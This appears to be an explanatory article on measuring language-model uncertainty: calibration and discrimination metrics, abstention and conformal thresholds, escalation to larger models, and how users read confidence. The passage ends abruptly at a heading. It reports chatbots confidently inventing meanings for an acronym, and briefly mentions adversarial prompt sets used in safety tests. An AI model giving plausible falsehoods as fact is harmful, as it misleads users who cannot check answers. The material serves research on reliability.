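# Uncertainty Measures for Language Models: User Safety, Fair Evaluation and the Problem of Varying Reasoning Paths

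## What a language model's uncertainty is and how its measures are judged

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one small step at a time. They will answer almost any question, sometimes wrongly, and their wrong answers are usually worded like their right ones. Researchers in uncertainty estimation look for a number, taken from the model itself, that separates right answers from wrong ones without checking them against outside facts.

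In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began its reply with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer, according to Kalai and colleagues, is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots said it didn't know or asked where the letters came from. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood presented as fact.

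Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) claim in the first sentence of *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that estimating a model's uncertainty matters for evaluating the model properly and for keeping its users safe. Both claims rest on cases like the one above.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose usually can't check the answer, so they have to rely mostly on how the reply is worded. Yet chatbots rarely refuse to answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public media organisations graded four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. The assistants refused 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%. The comparison is rough, because the study tested the free versions from mid-2025 and a count of refusals misses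 answers that hedge. Even so, the assistants gave many inaccurate answers where a refusal would have been the clearest warning.

The claim about evaluation is that a test which ignores uncertainty misdescribes the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, ask the reader to compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. One attaches low confidence to its mistakes, while the other's mistakes look exactly like its correct answers. A leaderboard of accuracy scores ranks the two as equals, though anyone who had to rely on one of them would want the former. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through the public reports for nine recent model families, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among them, they found dozens of benchmark results and no measurement of whether the model's confidence meant anything.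 (They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's older GPT-4 report did include such a measurement.)

Both claims assume that a usable number exists. Whether it does depends on how a model arrives at an answer.

### From the next token to the answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a next-token distribution, which gives each token in its vocabulary a probability based on the question and the text so far. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on one token. After "Billy woke up in a", an opening that Bigelow and colleagues use, it spreads over hotels, spaceships and many other possibilities. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats the shape of the distribution as itself a sign of uncertainty, with a peaked distribution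 meaning that the model is fairly certain of the next token and a flat one meaning that it is not.

Sampling picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next step. A setting called temperature, written $T$, sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is picked, by raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. At 0, the software takes the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

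The choice of a single token can determine the answer. Suppose a user asks who the current British head of state is, and the model starts by writing the current year. In an example from Bigelow and colleagues, "2021" leads to Queen Elizabeth and "2024" to King Charles. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model gives 2021 a probability of 0.6 and 2024 a probability of 0.4, and that everything after the year follows with certainty. If the user asks the question a thousand times at temperature 1, about 600 replies will name the Queen and 400 the King. This 60–40 split is the model's answer distribution for the question. The split becomes roughly 69–31 at temperature 0.5 and 55–45 at temperature 2.

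In general, for a question $x$ and a final answer $a$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} \; \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product multiplies the probability of each token in a complete response $y$, given the tokens before it, and the sum adds these products over every response that ends in $a$. Computing this sum is infeasible for a real model because even a short paragraph could be written in too many ways to enumerate. Researchers instead ask the model the same question many times and count how often it answers $a$. With a hundred repetitions, an estimated share of 60% is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

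At temperature 0, a model's runs can agree perfectly even when the model is uncertain. In the example, every run at that setting ends with the Queen, although the model still gives the other year a 40% chance.

Temperature 0 does not always produce the same text either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article for Thinking Machines, Horace He reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. The completions differed because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. With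 software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how, in models that write a reasoning trace (intermediate text before the final answer), tiny rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of thought and change accuracy.

So an answer distribution depends on both the model and its settings, and outsiders don't always control the settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the temperature a developer requests has no effect on that model. Asking it the same question repeatedly therefore shows its answer distribution only at the setting its maker has chosen.

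### How sure, how often right, and whether there is one answer

People use "uncertain" of a language model in at least three senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One sense of uncertainty is how sure the model is, meaning how concentrated its probabilities are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use "confidence" for a particular answer and "uncertainty" for the whole spread of answers to a question. A common measure of the spread is entropy, $-\sum_a P(a \mid x)\log_2 P(a \mid x)$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For example, one model might split its replies evenly between two answers, while another gives half its replies to one answer and 1% to each of fifty others. Both have a confidence of 0.5 in their top answer,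 but the entropy is 1 bit for the first model and about 3.8 bits for the second. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the literature often uses the two words interchangeably, and for many purposes this does no harm.

A model's uncertainty is separate from its accuracy, which can only be measured against an answer key. A model whose training data stopped in 2021 might name Queen Elizabeth as the reigning monarch in all of a thousand runs. Its answer distribution would then be concentrated entirely on one wrong answer.

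Researchers disagree about whether "certainty" should mean a degree of belief or a frequency. Bigelow and colleagues describe their approach as Bayesian and interpret the probabilities of a model's outcomes as its degree of belief. Calibration researchers treat certainty as the fraction of problems that the model answers correctly. A degree of belief can apply to a single question or to a task with no correct answer, such as the story writing that Bigelow and colleagues study. A frequency requires a batch of graded questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Degree of belief suits someone who wants to know what else a model might have written. A user who wants a warning needs the frequency, because a warning is useful only if the flagged answers are wrong more often. Much of the empirical work measures how well a model's degree of belief predicts how often it is right, and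 there is no guarantee in advance that it will.

A model can also be uncertain because the question has no single answer. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?" Even a perfect model could not settle on one reply without knowing which country is meant. The flip of a fair coin, an example used in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is a purer case because no extra information would improve on a forecast of 50% heads. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data or a web search can reduce it.

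Both kinds of uncertainty can make a model's answers vary, and the variation alone doesn't show which kind caused it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that even a model that has learned a subject thoroughly may give several different answers, because the question is ambiguous or because the correct answer can be put in several ways. Semantic entropy partly solves this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring their spread, but grouping removes only differences in wording. If a question about a capital could refer to either of two countries, the two capitals still count as different answers.

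The distinction matters mostly because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model look up or learn more when it lacks knowledge, and abstain (decline to answer) when the question is ambiguous. Abstaining seems too blunt a response to ambiguity. If a question lacks a detail, the model should ask for it, since a user who meant France would rather say so than get no answer. Current models are poor at this. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they rarely asked for clarification when simply answering. Supplying retrieved documents made such requests even rarer, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

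Ou and colleagues think that dividing uncertainty into uncertainty about the question and uncertainty from missing knowledge is too crude for language models. Both kinds mix in the same next-token distributions and carry forward from step to step, so they are hard to separate afterwards. Ou and colleagues prefer to sort uncertainty by where it enters: the input, the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), the next-token distribution, or the procedure that picks the tokens. This scheme suits an engineer looking for something to fix, but it is less helpful to a user, who needs to know whether to rephrase the question or find a better source.

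### Where the numbers come from

A model-based uncertainty measure draws on one of four sources. Token probabilities show how likely the model considered the words it produced. Self-report, or verbalized confidence, is the confidence the model states when asked, such as "80%". Internal activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to predict from them whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies this approach to models that make forecasts. Repeated answers to the same question show how consistent the model is.

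Which of these an outsider can use depends on their access to the model. Anyone can read a stated percentage or ask a question twenty times, but outsiders can read activations only if the model's parameters are public. For a closed model, they can get token probabilities only if the company supplies them through its programming interface. Some companies have done so, but developers in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, posted an error message with the words "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". One of them still got probabilities from GPT-5.1, so the restriction was not uniform at the time. A method that works well on an open model may therefore be of no use to a hospital that uses a closed one.

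The sources can also disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy self-reports, or the reverse, and they want every evaluation to state which signal it tested. Without that information, a statement like "this model is overconfident" has little meaning.

### Scoring a confidence score

To judge any of these measures, a researcher needs a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right. The researcher can then look for two separate good qualities in the measure.

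Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Kalai and colleagues explain this with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The actual values don't matter for this, only their order.

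The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect. For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name that explains very little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* has a better way to put it. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 means it always wins, and 0.5 is a coin toss. The Brier score takes in both virtues at once. It is the average squared distance between the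 confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

For example, a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of those are right.

Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in the 0.9 group and match in the 0.6 group. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

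AUROC measures how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones form 8,400 pairs. In 80 × 40 = 3,200 of them, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In another 4,000, both answers have the same confidence, so these add 2,000. In the remaining 1,200, the wrong answer has the higher confidence, so these add nothing. The AUROC is therefore 5,200 / 8,400, or about 0.62.

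In the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 41, and dividing it by the 200 answers gives a score of 0.205.

If this model instead gave every answer a confidence of 0.7, a case that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also use, the ECE would drop to zero, because 140 of the 200 answers are right. The score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for spotting errors, because it would give a reader no reason to check one answer before another. The table adds a third version, which relabels the 0.9 answers as 0.8 because only 80% of them are right.

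| Confidence attached to the same 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for half, 0.6 for half | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 for half, 0.6 for half | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |

Relabelling fixed the calibration but did not improve the discrimination, which is the usual result. Anyone with enough graded answers to similar questions can correct the scale of a confidence score, but rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same score.

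The Brier column puts the three versions in a sensible order, but only narrowly. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recommends the score because it penalises both miscalibration and poor discrimination, and *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that it breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. In the example, the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it depends only on accuracy. The model in the top row lowers its score by 0.01 by separating its answers into a better and a worse group (the resolution) and raises it by 0.005 through miscalibration, so nearly all of its score reflects how often it was right. A model with 95% accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.95 would score 0.0475, far better than any row in the table, but its confidence would not help users tell which answers were wrong. When models differ in accuracy, differences in their Brier scores may therefore reflect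 that accuracy more than the quality of their uncertainty estimates.

Researchers disagree about which measure should come first. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that self-reported percentages are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples comes in coarse steps, so neither number is a true probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because a model that inflated all its confidences equally would keep the same score. The choice depends on the use. Sending the least certain tenth of a batch of answers to a human reviewer requires only a good ranking. But a patient who reads "90% sure" takes the number literally, so calibration matters most for that patient. Reporting several measures together avoids having to choose one, as *Internal, Verbalised, and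 Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does with ECE, AUROC, Brier score and accuracy.

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are binned. If 70 of the 0.6 answers in the example were right instead of 60, that group would be underconfident by 0.1 and the other overconfident by 0.1. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.1. With all 200 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, so the ECE would be 0. Ten bins of equal width is a common choice, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

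All three measures also depend on judging whether each answer is right or wrong. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and sums. For a paragraph of free text, researchers judge correctness using human graders, another language model, or a count of the words shared with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues warn that this choice can profoundly affect an experiment's results. If a question has two good answers and the key lists only one, a model that confidently gives the other will look overconfident.

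## Using a confidence score to withhold or escalate an answer

A system can protect users by checking an answer's confidence score before showing the answer. If the score meets a threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the system replies that it doesn't know, or passes the question to a larger model, a search tool or a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to classify.

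### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, abstaining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, showing it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L,$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The correctness threshold is the confidence above which the system should answer rather than abstain. It depends on $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one. The threshold is 0.5 when the penalty equals the reward, and 0.9 when the penalty is nine times the reward. When there is no penalty, as on most accuracy benchmarks, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess. The model can't determine $L$, so a person has to decide, for example, how much worse a wrong drug dose is than no dose.

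For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing $L = 9$ points for each wrong one. Its confidence is 0.95 on 600 answers, 0.6 on 300 and 0.2 on 100. The scores are calibrated, so 570, 180 and 20 of these answers are right. If the system shows every answer, the 770 right ones gain 770 points and the 230 wrong ones lose 2,070, for a total of −1,300. If it shows only answers with confidence above 0.9, it gains 570 points and loses 270, for a total of 300.

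Now suppose the top group is right only 75% of the time, while the model still reports 0.95. The three groups are still in the correct order, but the same rule now earns 450 points and loses 1,350, for a total of −900. A system that never answered would have scored 0. The ranking still shows which answers to withhold first, but deciding how many to withhold requires calibrated scores.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Terven and colleagues put 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA to the open model Qwen3-14B. They then asked the model whether each of its answers was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence score. Their scoring rule is the one above in different units: with a threshold $\tau$, a right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65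 and 0.85, filtering by the raw scores let through answers to 71% of the questions and earned −0.075 points per question, which is worse than answering none of them. Rescaling the scores using 500 other graded questions left their ranking unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.78, but the filter then let through answers to only 20% of the questions and earned 0.024 points per question.

### Risk and coverage

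Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with setting out the trade-off between them in 2010. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a risk–coverage curve. In the calibrated example the curve has three points:

| Answers shown | Coverage | Risk | Points if $L = 9$ | Points if $L = 1$ |
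|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.95 only | 60% | 5% | 300 | 540 |
| Confidence 0.6 and above | 90% | 17% | −600 | 600 |
| All | 100% | 23% | −1,300 | 540 |

The best point on the curve depends on the cost of an error, which is why it differs between the last two columns. If the confidence score were no better than random, the curve would be flat at 23%, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the error rate among the remaining answers. The area under the curve summarizes a score's quality across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

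Two systems are hard to compare if they answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine two models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. The first attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second gives far more right answers but also more wrong ones. These results don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

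Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal coverage, to find out whether developers should train a model to abstain or leave that decision to a filter outside it. They used three open models and three sets of factual questions. Models trained only for accuracy, with a probe as the filter, had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below that of TruthRL, a method that rewards a model for abstaining rather than erring. Their average error rate was also 8 and 9 points below those of two other kinds of abstention training. The filter's threshold can be moved at any time, which helps a company that wants to use one model for both a quiz app and a pharmacy. Retraining the TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining, by contrast, changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

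No score, however good, can push risk down for free. Suppose a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of questions and the operator will accept an error rate of at most $\alpha$ among the answers shown. Even a perfect filter, which withheld only wrong answers, would have to withhold a share of at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For the example model and a 5% target, this minimum is 19%, but the model's imperfect score raises the share of questions refused to 40%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates the minimum for several datasets. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, five open models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so meeting a 10% target would have required refusing at least 78% of the questions. Anyone with a few hundred graded answers can calculate this minimum before building a filter.

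### What conformal abstention guarantees

An operator who doesn't trust a model's confidence scores can set the threshold from graded examples instead. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for doing this with a guarantee on the error rate. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, count 106 studies that apply it to language models. The methods treat the model as a black box. In their comparison, methods that didn't use token probabilities tended to land closer to their promised error rates than those that did, which helps users of closed models, who often can't see those probabilities.

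The version for abstention comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. The operator collects $n$ calibration questions with known answers and chooses $\alpha$, the share of questions on which a wrong answer is tolerable. For each question the model gives one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 0.9. The score is the number of the ten that agree with the first, with the model itself as the judge of agreement. For any threshold $\lambda$, let $W(\lambda)$ be the number of wrong answers that the system would still show. The operator picks the lowest threshold for which

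$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The calculation adds 1 to this count in case the next question, which nobody has graded, also gets a wrong answer. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, no threshold can meet a 5% target, so the system must refuse every question.

The guarantee is that the next question will get a wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets. It requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one pool satisfy this. The scores don't have to be calibrated, or even informative, since poor scores only lead to more refusals.

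Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemini Pro, using puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system answered 6.5% of the questions wrongly and refused 11%. With a score based on token probabilities, the system also met the target but refused 22%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well.

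The guarantee is easy to misread because it limits errors as a share of all questions, including the refused ones. A system that refuses 90% of questions and answers 4% wrongly meets a 5% target, although 40% of the answers it shows are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls the error rate among the answers shown, which is closer to what a user would want to know. Its method estimates that rate for each threshold on the calibration set, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. The first guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that a single deployment, with its own calibration set, can therefore exceed the target without contradicting the guarantee.

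A bigger problem is that users' questions change. According to a bound in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the error rate can then exceed the target by as much as the total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new questions. With a 5% target, the error rate could reach 15% if a new kind of question replaces 10% of the traffic. If all the questions are new, the bound allows any error rate.

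Kotte set confidence thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, aiming for 10% errors among the answers shown. The thresholds missed that target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard tests because the models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong, so any rule that met the target would have had to refuse at least a third of them. A monitor that kept rechecking its own error rate met the target in all 16 cases, but it needed the correct result for every question, including those it had refused, which few operators could supply.

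Terven and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a better score, which came from a separate copy of the model trained to judge answers. On TriviaQA, this score raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among the answers shown from 23% to 14.5%. When they used it on NQ-Open without recalibrating, it still ranked answers much better than the original score (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), but the system averaged −0.012 points per question, less than if it had never answered. At the 0.85 threshold, 34% of the answers shown were wrong, when at most 15% should have been. Strict grading explains part of this. After a person reviewed some of the answers and accepted several that the automatic grader had rejected, the average rose to −0.004 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

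### Wrong answers, unanswerable questions and unsafe replies

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* that withholding uncertain answers helps. They tested Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies people prefer. They computed three scores from token probabilities, including semantic entropy, and a fourth by counting hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the reply.

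Semantic entropy was the best measure for detecting wrong answers on most datasets. Hedge words were almost useless for this purpose. The RLHF model answered 84.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Withholding the most uncertain 5% of answers raised its accuracy on the rest to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all the measures performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.60.

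The result was the opposite for unanswerable questions, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.60, while counting hedge words reached 0.75 for the RLHF model. A filter based on hedge words caught about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly refused 10% of the answerable ones.

Tomani and colleagues tested safety with AttaQ and AutoDAN, two sets of prompts written to draw out harmful replies. The smallest RLHF model replied safely to about 92% of the prompts in each set. When they withheld the 10% of replies to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, the share of safe replies among the rest rose to 95.1% on AttaQ and 99.4% on AutoDAN. This removed nearly all the unsafe replies on AutoDAN but fewer than half on AttaQ.

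The safety result depended on RLHF. The scores were mostly near chance for the model without it, and also for Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained on example conversations. A plausible reason is that only a model trained to refuse harmful requests is unsure when it answers one. Uncertainty can't replace a safety filter, because a confidence score estimates whether an answer is correct, and correct instructions for making a poison are still dangerous.

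Withholding answers also keeps good ones from users. Tomani and colleagues' TriviaQA figures imply that, of every 100 answers, the filter withheld about 10 wrong ones and 15 right ones. That removed nearly two-thirds of the errors. The filter for unanswerable questions would do worse where such questions are rare. If 50 in every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, it would refuse 25 of them, along with 95 answerable ones.

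Zhang and colleagues report much better figures for semantic entropy, with about 85% of the answers it withheld being wrong on average. Their models were smaller and made many more errors, so any withheld answer was more likely to be wrong. The same filter will therefore look worse as models improve, because a larger share of the answers it withholds will be right. Again, $L$ determines whether avoiding 10 errors justifies losing 15 correct answers. The filter is well worth using at $L = 9$, but at $L = 1$ the user would be better off without it.

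### Passing the question on

A refusal is worth nothing in the scoring rule, but handing the question to someone or something better may be worth a good deal. If passing it on earns $v$ points on average, after paying for the extra work, the system should answer by itself only when

$$p > \frac{L + v}{1 + L}.$$

If a human expert is always right and consulting them deducts 0.6 points per question, then $v = 0.4$. With $L = 9$, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.94. In the calibrated example, escalating the 400 questions that the system used to refuse earns 160 points, which raises the total from 300 to 460.

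With a larger model in place of the expert, $v$ varies from question to question, and the small model's uncertainty indicates it only indirectly. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this on 250 GSM8K problems with a small and a large version of Google's open Gemma 3 model. They sampled ten answers from the small model and computed a simplified semantic entropy, which predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87 but whether the large model would fix them with an AUROC of only 0.73. Both models were wrong on 43% of the problems, so escalating those gained nothing.

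The 0.87 is also far above what Tomani and colleagues found on the same kind of problem. The two studies used different models, but the way they compared answers may also matter. Pishehvar and colleagues compared only the final answers extracted from each response, because they had found that extra detail in the full text made agreeing answers look different.

Escalation still improved accuracy. The small model alone solved 37% of the problems and the large one 48%. Sending the most uncertain 56% to the large model raised accuracy to 53%, compared with about 44% when the same number were sent at random. The combination beat the large model because the small one was sometimes right where the large one was wrong. For the same reason, about 4% of the escalations replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

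Escalation lowered the total cost with five samples per problem, but not with ten. Pishehvar and colleagues assumed that one answer from the large model costs as much as 12 from the small one, so sending everything to the large model would have cost 12 units per problem. Ten samples for every problem plus the escalations cost 16.7 units. With five samples, the total fell to between 9.8 and 11.6 units, with accuracy at least equal to the large model's. They also found that sampling was unnecessary on made-up arithmetic problems, where semantic entropy predicted errors well but so did a rule that counted digits and operations in the question.

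Other experiments on routing have had mixed results. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) paired a small and a large Llama model on five datasets covering code, maths and general knowledge. Calibrated confidence gave better accuracy than raw confidence, whatever share of the questions the small model answered itself. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the next-token distributions of small models had the same near-zero entropy whether the answer was right or wrong, so an entropy threshold could not separate the two.

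The last model in a chain can do more harm than good. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes five models, each trained with a different penalty for wrong answers, from 10 down to 0. The most cautious model goes first, and each "I don't know" sends the question to the next. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the first four models answered 88.5% of questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, and left 4.6% unanswered. Letting the fifth model guess at the rest added 1.4 percentage points of right answers and 3.1 of wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, using the fifth model is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.

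Escalating a question to a larger model doesn't help if that model doesn't know the answer either. Pishehvar and colleagues abandoned routing for PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, because both of their models lacked the knowledge. Looking the answer up makes more sense in such cases. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes AI agents that use their uncertainty to decide when to call a tool or search for information.

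When a model relies on retrieval, the retrieved text may not support any answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by replacing the passage that a question depended on with a different one. On CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, a filter based on semantic entropy still answered most of the questions, while the paper's own rule, which uses an ensemble of models, answered between 4% and 8%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because no threshold on semantic entropy could make that filter as strict as the paper's rule was on the original passages.

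Human review avoids the main drawback of refusing, because a reviewer can approve a right answer instead of discarding it. Tomani and colleagues' TriviaQA figures imply that a reviewer who checked the most uncertain quarter of the answers and never erred would correct about 10 of the 16 mistakes in every 100 answers, raising accuracy from 84% to about 94% without refusing any questions. The other five or six mistakes would reach the user unreviewed, because the model's repeated answers agreed too closely to trigger a review.

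## How people respond to stated uncertainty

A system that withholds doubtful answers decides for the user which answers are worth seeing. It could instead show every answer with some sign of how far to trust it, and let the user believe the answer, check it or ignore it. This way no correct answers are withheld, but even a perfectly calibrated score helps only if the user notices it, reads it correctly and acts differently because of it, mostly when the answer is wrong.

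### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Most chatbots display no score, so users have to judge an answer from its text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

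GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. GPT-4o mini, which Steyvers and colleagues list as GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. All three models are old and much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures probably don't apply to newer models, though the way people read an explanation has likely changed less.

For comparison, the researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true, as Terven and colleagues did. Participants never saw these confidence values. The calibration gap is the difference between the participants' calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUROCs.

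| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

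With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.6 for every model, while the AUROC of the models' own confidence was at least 0.75. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

The calibration gap was less consistent across models. It was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, mainly because people overestimated the models, but only 0.024 for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions may have inflated the gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which left them with an unusually hard set. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident in the model on the harder set. The question selection can't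 explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on which answers people trusted more.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

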